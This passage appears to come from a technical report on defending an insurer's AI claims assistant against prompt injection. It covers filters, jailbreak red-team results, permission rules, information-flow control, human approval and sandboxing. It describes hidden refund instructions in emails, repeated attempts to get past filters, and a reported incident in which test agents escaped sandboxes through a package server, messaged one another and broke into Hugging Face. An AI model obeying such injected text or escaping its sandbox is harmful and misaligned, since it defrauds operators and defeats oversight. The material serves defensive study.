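Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, describes replacing long-lived keys with MCP tokens that expire quickly and work for only one server. If the gateway's payment token expires after ten minutes, a thief can use a stolen copy for ten minutes at most. But malicious code still running on the gateway can steal the next token, so expiry helps most after the insurer has removed the intruder. The insurer also depends on the service that issues the tokens being available all day. Where a supplier accepts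 only permanent keys, the insurer can use a separate key for each purpose and replace them regularly.

Some gateways have weaknesses of their own. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source gateway for personal AI assistants that loads community plugins without verifying signatures and keeps no audit trail. Metere built a modified version that can require signed plugins. Each of its log entries also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can detect an altered or missing entry. The linked log would be useful for R2, although an intruder who controls the gateway could still write new false entries. The modified version passes 356 tests, but Metere wrote them, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

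### When the gateway stops working

A gateway fails closed if a fault stops all requests, and fails open if requests continue without the usual checks. A gateway on the only route to the server normally fails closed when it crashes, because nothing is left to forward the requests. It is harder to predict what happens when only one part breaks:

| Faulty part | If the gateway fails open | If the gateway fails closed |
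|---|---|---|
| Login service | Callers get in without identification, so R1 fails | Handlers who need a new token can't use the assistant |
| Log storage | Calls go unrecorded, so R2 fails | Nobody can use the assistant until the log works again |
| Quota counter | One user may overload the server | The gateway refuses everyone, including users well within their quota |

The insurer needs the gateway to fail closed in the first two cases, because even a few unidentified or unrecorded calls violate R1 or R2. The insurer could reasonably let the quota counter fail open for an hour, since neither requirement depends on it.

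An operator can also deliberately configure a gateway to let violations through. Metere's program has a mode that mostly warns and a strict mode that refuses anything the operator has not allowed. The operator chooses the mode at start-up and can change it only by restarting the program. Warnings help operators find legitimate work that a new rule would block. If the insurer left its gateway in a warning mode for the login check, R1 would remain unmet even though every part was working.

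When the gateway fails closed, the insurer loses working time because customers' emails wait in a queue and handlers settle urgent claims by hand. A second gateway reduces the interruptions, but it doubles the number of machines to maintain and gives an attacker another place to look for credentials. It also doesn't help if both gateways depend on the same login service and that service fails.

During a long outage, somebody will be tempted to connect the claims system directly to the model server. If the insurer wants to allow this in an emergency, it should decide in advance who may open the connection, set the connection to close automatically after a few hours, and report the calls made through it as exceptions to R1 and R2.

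## Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model

The insurer's gateway lets a hostile email through because the request comes from a permitted program with a valid token. Stopping the email requires judging the text itself. An input filter does this before the text reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before anyone receives it. The rule the insurer would most like a filter to meet is R4, that no outside text may cause a refund.

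### From a score to a decision

Most filters are classifiers, programs that learn to sort text from labelled examples. Building and running one takes four steps:

1. Training data: developers collect texts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Score: the trained classifier gives each new text a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful.
3. Threshold: the operator picks the score above which the filter acts.
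4. Action: the filter blocks the text, sends it to a person, or does something milder.

Suppose the insurer's filter scores an email with a hidden instruction to issue a refund at 0.97, an angry customer's email saying "you must refund me today" at 0.60, and a change of address at 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both the attack and the angry customer's email. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the customer's email through, but also lets through a more politely worded attack that scores 0.8.

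No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, so developers often first decide how many false positives (harmless texts wrongly flagged) they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many pairs of thresholds for an input and an output filter. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits, one of which was that the false positive rate on a set of real conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

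Anthropic has since set some thresholds much more cautiously. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It likewise launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's own tests.

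What a filter does when triggered matters as much as its threshold. When the biology filter fires, the user gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, which makes a false positive less annoying. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash after Fable 5's documentation revealed that the model would weaken its answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic soon made the intervention visible and, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff". It also explained that hiding the filter was attractive because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust.

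The insurer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Telling senders that a filter has held their email shows an attacker which wording failed, but telling them nothing leaves an honest customer with a flooded kitchen waiting for a reply that isn't coming. The best compromise is probably to send flagged emails to an employee and reply with a neutral note that a person will handle the claim.

### Stopping an answer midway

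Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so an output filter has to decide before it has the whole text. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. If $x_{1:t}$ is the answer up to token $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the filter stops the answer at the first $t$ for which

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_{1:t}) > \theta$$

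Training such a filter is awkward because the labels apply to whole answers. A harmful answer and a harmless one may both begin "Certainly, here is some background". A classifier that has to predict the final label from those words can only guess, although the words themselves are harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from the same company, dealt with this by weighting the training penalty at each token:

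$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the filter's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the filter can treat a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, as it should, because one alarm ends the answer. The averaging prevents a single odd word from ending the answer.

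The surrounding software also has to enforce the filter's decisions. In the 2025 tests, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one attack look at first like a complete success. The insurer can avoid streaming because its assistant replies by email, so the filter can check the finished reply before it goes out.

### Four designs and the access they need

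The simplest filter is a set of fixed rules. The insurer could convert every email to plain text, so that white-on-white writing becomes visible, and reject any message over 5,000 words. These deterministic controls are cheap and predictable, but a rule that searches for the words "ignore your instructions" misses any attack that is worded differently.

A small classifier generalises better. Developers offer ready-made ones, usually called guard models or guardrails, with about 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Operators can download one and run it beside the main model.

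An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it a written policy and asking whether a text breaks it. Changing the policy requires no training, which suits a small firm. But the judge is slower and more expensive than a trained filter, and because it processes the hostile email, an attacker can write the email to mislead it too. When Sharma and colleagues compared their trained filters with three versions of a prompted judge, the filters stopped more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run.

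The fourth design, an activation probe, uses the main model's own calculations. At each token a model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} a_t + b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed $a_t$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

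| Design | What the operator needs | Closed model behind a vendor's interface | Abandoned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The text | Works | Works |
| Small classifier | The text, plus a guard model or labelled examples | Works | Works |
| Language model as judge | The text and a written policy | Works | Works |
| Activation probe | The model's activations at every token | Only the vendor can add one | Possible if the operator modifies the server program and trains the probe |

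The insurer has its model's weights, so it could build a probe, but it would have to change a server program that nobody maintains and train a new probe whenever it changed the model. Filters that need only text still work after the model is changed, and can still work after someone tampers with it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, finds that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

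*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, telling Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures are measured against that classifier, so they don't account for attacks that both missed.

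Self-assessment marks conversations for later review, while other filters work in real time, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Self-assessment doesn't block anything. An operator could try it with any model that follows instructions. But it seems a poor match for R4, because an email that misleads the insurer's old model may well mislead its self-assessment too.

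### Anthropic's filters, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more detailed tests of its filters than most developers have. The tests cover misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacker in these tests is the user, who attempts a jailbreak by wording requests to get past the model's safeguards. The results apply only partly to the insurer, because a prompt injection arrives in text written by someone else and the user is innocent.

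The 2025 filters are called constitutional because they start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers on both kinds of topic, translated and reworded them, and added attacks written by another model. They then used this data to train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs.

For the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,700 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

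A less strict version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test with synthetic attacks, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a filtered model. The model withstood them for five days, but in the last two days of the challenge four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

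The 2025 design judged the question and answer separately, which was one weakness because an answer can look harmless without its question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the two together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges, and later replaced that first classifier with a probe.

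In the final version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either part alone because the two make rather different mistakes.

Paid attackers tested each version. A success in the table means that one attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

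| System | Successes and attempts | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

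The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design, which had a rate of 0.073%.

The gain in robustness is the least certain. The last system may well be the strongest, but one success in 198,000 attempts is too few to establish that. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three older systems. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the prizes and half the questions between campaigns.

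In every one of these tests, people who could keep adapting their attempts eventually got something past the filter.

### Guard models that anyone can use

The insurer can't buy Anthropic's filters for its own model, but it can download a guard model. Researchers usually compare these by their F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

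$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect filter scores 1, or 100 on the scale that some papers use.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages and cultures, tested models downloaded from Hugging Face. In English, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26 and a model from the Qwen family scored 98.56, while older guards trained only on English, such as Llama Guard 3, scored much lower. Every model family scored highest in English. The researchers call the English results "a deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with less training data.

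Training data explains much of this gap. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guards built on the same model. The one trained on English averaged about 64 across the test languages, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged about 82. *IndicGuard* (2026) reported an average F1 score for ten Indic languages only about 0.01 below English. In both cases developers tested their own products, so the results are better evidence that a guard can learn another language than of how it would perform on someone else's test.

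The test labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that an English benchmark labelled many harmless prompts harmful, which made its guard appear to miss more than it did. The complaint is fair, but the developers judged the labels by their own guard's constitution, which naturally favours the guard.

*BabelSafe* (2026) compared 11 multilingual guards and also offers one of its own. It highlights a guard's low false-positive rate only if the guard catches at least half of the harmful texts. This is a sensible precaution that any buyer could copy, since a filter that never flags anything has no false positives.

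An attacker can choose which language to write in, so the insurer should judge a guard by the language it handles worst. The insurer could also add a fixed rule that sends an employee any email in a language it hasn't tested. None of these scores measures how well a guard detects a hidden instruction to a claims assistant, so the insurer would have to test that on its own emails.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

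Suppose the insurer finds an excellent filter, which catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless emails. It receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 10 are attacks. On an average day:

- The filter catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 attacks.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless emails.

About one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes nearly 34 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. Because almost all the alarms are false, those people may well be approving emails without reading them by the second week.

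This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful texts than real traffic does. The same filter has an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set that is half attacks, but on the insurer's emails its precision falls to about 1% and its F1 score to about 0.02.

A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal. At 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest system, the insurer would get 50 false alarms a day alongside its 10 true ones, and two people could check them all in a morning. But Anthropic's filter looks for weapons topics, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation, while the insurer's has to pick out improper refund requests from thousands of proper ones.

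The insurer could also copy Anthropic's two stages and run a second filter on the 1,010 flagged emails. If that filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, only about 10 false alarms would remain, and the two filters together would still catch 9.8 of the 10 attacks. But two filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this estimate suggests.

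### The odds over many attempts

The filter misses 1% of attacks, which sounds acceptable until the attacker tries again. If each attempt has an independent chance $m$ of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

| Attempts | Filter misses 1% | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

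If a filter misses 1% of attacks, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 69 attempts. A program can write and send 69 emails in a few minutes.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Sending the same email a hundred times is in effect one attempt, because most filters give the same text the same score each time. If all the attacker's emails share a feature that the filter recognises, none may get through. But an attacker who learns from each failure improves, and one who happens on a language the filter handles badly may succeed at once. The formula is only approximate, but it shows why a percentage measured on single attempts is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

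### What defenders can do about repeated attempts

Defenders reply that real attackers don't get unlimited attempts. After the public challenge, Anthropic pointed out that it had left its filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them. Three measures limit $k$.

The first is to ban accounts. If the insurer stops accepting emails from a sender after five alarms, that sender's chance of success is at most about 5%. But twenty senders with five attempts each have a hundred attempts in total, which brings the chance that at least one succeeds back to 63%. Ansari lists queries spread over many fake accounts as a threat for this reason. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case where Anthropic shut accounts down, but one user had reached Claude from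 an unsupported region through rented American servers and an automatically generated account.

Bans also affect innocent users. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that one user claimed OpenAI had banned him for using its coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer said users should not lose accounts for that and called the blocks largely accidental. Anthropic now considers account trust signals to reduce wrongly blocked requests. An insurer can hardly ban a customer from making claims, but it can temporarily have an employee handle all of that customer's emails.

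Rate limits work in a similar way. A limit per email address achieves little, because new addresses are free. A limit per insurance policy is better, because an attacker has to buy a policy or take over a customer's account to get more attempts. But it doesn't cover everyone who can put text in front of the assistant. For example, a dishonest garage could hide the same instruction in the invoices of a hundred different customers.

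The third measure is to retrain the filter against a method that has already got past it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards before the launch. The insurer has nobody to do this work and would depend on the supplier of its guard model.

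All three measures require the operator to notice the attempts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters had flagged. Anthropic had to recheck the transcripts with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. The insurer should therefore send a harmless test attack through its filter every day and check that an alarm arrives.

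The defenders' reply is stronger for weapons than for refunds. A filter that lets through an occasional fragment may still protect people well against somebody trying to build a weapon, who needs many detailed answers and can't easily tell whether they are correct. Somebody trying to steal from the insurer needs only one success and knows it worked as soon as the money arrives.

### Whether a filter can meet R4

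A filter alone cannot meet R4. Even the excellent filter in the example misses one attack every ten days, or about 36 a year, if attackers never improve. With the £200 limit, those misses could cost up to about £7,300 a year. The insurer may tolerate that loss, but R4 forbids every such refund.

A better filter wouldn't solve this. The proof shows that no fast filter works for every model. Even a better filter would also miss the customer who claims £900 for a £90 repair, because nothing in the email or the refund request shows that the figure is false.

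A filter is still worth having if the insurer can check its alarms. It would stop most crude attacks before the model processes them, and a sudden rise in alarms would warn the insurer that someone is attempting an attack. If the insurer weakened R4 to a loss limit, a filter could also help it stay under that limit, but R4 as written requires a control that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

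## Limits on an AI component's actions, data and network

If a hostile email passes the filter and misleads the insurer's model into requesting a refund for the attacker, the damage depends on what the software around the model allows. The NCSC's David C recommended deterministic controls for this, and permission rules, data tracking and network isolation can all be deterministic. Many systems also ask a person to approve important actions, which again requires judging content.

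### Permission rules on tool calls

A language model can't move money by itself. It writes text, and if the text has the form of a tool call, the application around the model decides whether to run it. A permission check works at that point:

1. The model writes a call, for example `issue_refund(claim=4417, amount=90)`.
2. The wrapper reads the tool's name and the arguments, which are the values in brackets.
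3. It finds the rule for this tool and looks up the facts the rule needs, such as whether claim 4417 is open.
4. It runs the call, refuses it or refers it to an employee.
5. It records the call and the decision.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing every such rule as a list of seven items:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

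The insurer's claims assistant ($a$) may issue a refund ($x$) from the claims account ($r$) if the claim is open, the payee is the policyholder and the amount is at most £200 ($\phi$). The wrapper allows a call that meets these conditions and refers any other call to an employee ($\delta$). It logs the call ($\epsilon$), and the head of claims is responsible for the rule ($o$). The owner's name is easy to leave blank, and then nobody updates the rule when the assistant gets a new tool.

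Koch also says a rule suits this kind of check if the wrapper can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule needs little interpretation, and a later correction would come too late. In his example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and human approval for purchases above €5,000 both qualify. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly doesn't, because a program can't determine what is fair. Koch reports no experiments, but his criteria agree with Schneider's results on which policies a monitor can enforce.

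Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful series of calls. Fifty refunds of £190 on fifty different claims would each comply with the insurer's rule but cost £9,500 in total. The wrapper therefore needs a running total for the day as well as a limit for each claim.

Rules also fail when the tool they permit is too powerful. A rule that allows any Python program in effect allows anything Python can do on that machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's programming agent had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program. Koch notes that permission checks work best when designers have already limited the available tools. The insurer can limit them more easily than a programmer can, because its assistant needs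 only a few.

Even a narrow rule cannot check where a value came from. It allows a £90 refund to the right customer whether the amount came from the insurer's records or from a line of white text.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and co-authors published in 2025, records the origin of every value and checks it before each tool call. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line. Suppose a claims handler types "refund the customer on claim 4417 for the repair in the latest email":

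1. The planning model receives only the handler's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the repair cost, looks up the customer's account and issues the refund. The email can't add or remove a step, because the planning model never receives it.
2. The interpreter starts the program, fetches the email and marks its text as coming from outside.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and returns the repair cost. A hidden instruction may mislead this model, but all the model can do is return a wrong value, say £900.
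4. The interpreter marks the £900 as coming from outside too, because it derives from the email.
5. Before the refund, the interpreter compares the origin of each argument with the insurer's policy. The account came from the claims record and passes. The amount came from an email, so the interpreter stops the call if the policy requires a trusted amount.

Willison described the two-model arrangement before CaMeL and called it the dual LLM pattern. By itself, it protects the order of the steps but not the values, so the £900 would still reach the payment tool. CaMeL's check on the values' origins stops that. This puts CaMeL among the systems that Pant and colleagues' proof exempts.

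*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. Its planner works step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance, and it can read trusted results directly. When a tool returns something untrusted, the system stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without processing the text.

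Each piece of data has a label, either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). When the system combines data, the result takes the less trusted label, an operation written $\sqcup$. The strictest policy permits an important call only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call the tool and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments. One untrusted argument is enough to block the call. An operator can relax this for particular arguments. For a tool that sends messages, for example, the policy might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

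Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a refund. FIDES can put that question to a reading model that can only answer "yes" or "no". Such an answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The answer can still be wrong, and an attacker who controls it could make the assistant start a refund procedure, but couldn't choose the payee.

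### Security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It has 97 tasks from users and 36 from attackers, who hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. The researchers paired each user task with every attack in the same setting. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the last column weights the four settings equally:

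| Design | Successful injections | Workspace tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| Agent that can't read any hidden text, with policy checks | 0 | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 46% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
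| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Policy checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent, but they more than halved the number of tasks it could complete. FIDES recovered some of that loss but still completed only half the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The task figures come from runs without attacks, so they show the loss in normal use.

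Much of the loss comes from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making needless calls. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But better models can't eliminate the loss entirely, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

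The zeros also depend on how the data was labeled. AgentDojo doesn't mark fields as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no such list and has to guess which fields an attacker might reach. If the insurer trusts the "notes" field in its claims record, but customers can fill in that field through a web form, the check will pass any hostile text they enter as trusted.

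The researchers also excluded some results that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, including attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing any tool call. Excluding these is reasonable if the aim is to protect tool calls. But for the insurer, the changed text could be the summary on which an employee bases a payment.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together and adapts AgentDojo to test them. Passing data between agents creates a new problem for data tracking. If a claims agent sends "£900" to a payments agent as plain text, the record of where the figure came from can be lost, and the payments agent may treat a message from another agent as trusted.

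Planning may be the hardest step for an operator with an old model, since even GPT-4o struggled with it. But the insurer's assistant does the same few jobs every day, so a programmer could write the plans for them once, by hand, and use the model only for reading. This would make the assistant less flexible, but the insurer would no longer depend on the model to plan.

### One customer's data in another's reply

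The same method can enforce most of R3, which keeps one customer's data from anyone else. FIDES can label each piece of data with the people allowed to read it. Text that draws on two sources gets only the readers that both have in common. If Ms Adams and the claims staff may read her file, and Mr Brown and the claims staff may read his, only the staff may read a text based on both:

$$\{\text{Adams}, \text{staff}\} \cap \{\text{Brown}, \text{staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

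When the assistant tries to email such a text to Mr Brown, the policy engine blocks the email because he isn't on the list. Unlike a filter, the engine doesn't have to recognise Ms Adams's address in the text, so it also blocks translated text. The engine is less restrictive than keeping the second file out of the prompt, because the assistant can still use both files to prepare a note for the staff.

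The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the assistant sends Mr Brown a standard letter about flood damage only when Ms Adams's file contains a flood claim. The letter includes nothing from her file, but he can learn something about her from its arrival. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking nearly every outgoing message once the agent had read anything confidential. Labels also don't help against a forged sender, because they depend on the claims system to identify the reader.

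### A refund that an email can't fill in

Under R4, no outside text may cause a refund, but the permission rules still let an email supply the amount and prompt the decision. The insurer can remove both by changing the refund tool so that it accepts nothing except a claim number. The payment system then fetches everything else from the claims record, where the assistant has no write access:

| Part of the refund | Trusted source | What an email can still do |
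|---|---|---|
| Claim number | The case that the claims system has open | Open the wrong case, if the attacker forges the sender |
| Payee | The account on file | Nothing |
| Amount | A figure that an employee enters after checking the invoice | Mislead the employee with a false invoice |
| Decision to pay | An employee's approval in the claims system | Mislead the employee, directly or through the assistant's summary |

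A hostile email might contain a hidden instruction to refund £900 to a new account. The model that reads the email may obey and return the amount and the account, but the refund tool has no field for either. If the assistant calls the tool anyway, the payment system refuses the refund because the claim has no approval. This is true however the email is worded, including wording that no filter has processed before.

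Outside text can therefore no longer cause a refund through the assistant alone, which is as much of R4 as a fixed rule can provide. The remaining risk is that a false invoice persuades the employee, as it might have done before the insurer had an assistant.

The assistant adds a new way to mislead the employee, because she may rely on its summary. A hostile email to the insurer could make the summary read "invoice checked, matches the estimate". Data tracking would correctly label this sentence as untrusted, but she has to read untrusted text to do her job. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FIDES, where an email can instruct the reading model to produce an empty summary.

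The insurer can reduce the risk by showing her the invoice and the claims record next to the summary, and leaving the amount blank. She then has to find the figure in the invoice herself. This takes longer than clicking a button, so the assistant saves less time.

### How often people say no

Human approval works as a control only if people sometimes refuse. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To find out whether they are, the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

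Anthropic's classifier, which evaluates each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, which also lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, so a programmer protecting her own files might be more careful. The artificial environment is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

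The classifier can't replace a fixed rule. It missed 11% of the commands in this experiment and, after improvements, 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so nearly all the resistance there came from the models themselves, and the insurer's old model can't be expected to resist as well.

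More encouragingly, Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections surely concern taste rather than safety, but they indicate that people read the plans. Approvers are likely to pay more attention when requests are rare and each requires a real decision. The insurer should therefore ask for one approval per refund and none for file lookups, and use fixed rules to reject impossible requests before anyone reads them.

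It could also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a false claim that any careful reader would refuse. If most employees approve it, the approval step isn't protecting R4.

### Isolating the process and its network

All these checks are useless if the assistant can reach the payment system or the internet without passing through them. Isolation closes the other routes, usually in four steps:

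1. The operator runs the component in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains only the files and programs it needs. The sandbox can be a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own and so separates the two more strongly.
2. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks all outgoing connections by default.
3. The operator lists the few destinations that the component needs.
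4. The firewall logs blocked attempts and alerts somebody, because a component that tries to leave may have been misled.

The insurer's model server needs no internet connection because it only has to answer the gateway, so the list in step 3 can be empty. If an email or a hidden backdoor makes the server try to send customer files to an outside address, the connection fails.

The part of the assistant that writes emails is harder to confine because it has to send text to outsiders. A firewall can restrict it to the company's mail server, but can't distinguish a proper reply from one that contains another customer's data. The labels of R3 are used to make that distinction.

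Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Every exception made to add a capability is also a possible way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI discovered twice in 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents left their sandboxes during tests of their hacking ability and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. No outsider had misled the agents. The tests contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck on those 198 looked for the answers elsewhere.

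OpenAI had designed the boundary to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and to log each model's network activity. Agents on separate tasks were also supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had no direct connection to the internet but needed software packages, so the company gave them access to an internal server that fetched packages from the internet for them.

The agents had no direct internet access, but the package server did. The agents found flaws in the server, some of them previously unknown, and made it forward requests other than those for packages. They also used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI had treated "no direct internet access" as "no internet access", which was true only while the server did nothing but deliver packages.

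OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. After the package server failed in early July, the company repaired its known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection a day later.

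The company then changed both the boundary and the response to alarms:

- It removed the package server from the research environment.
- High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster of computers.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a cached copy of the web where a task needs it.
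- Technical controls prevent workloads from changing their own network restrictions.
- If the responders to a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

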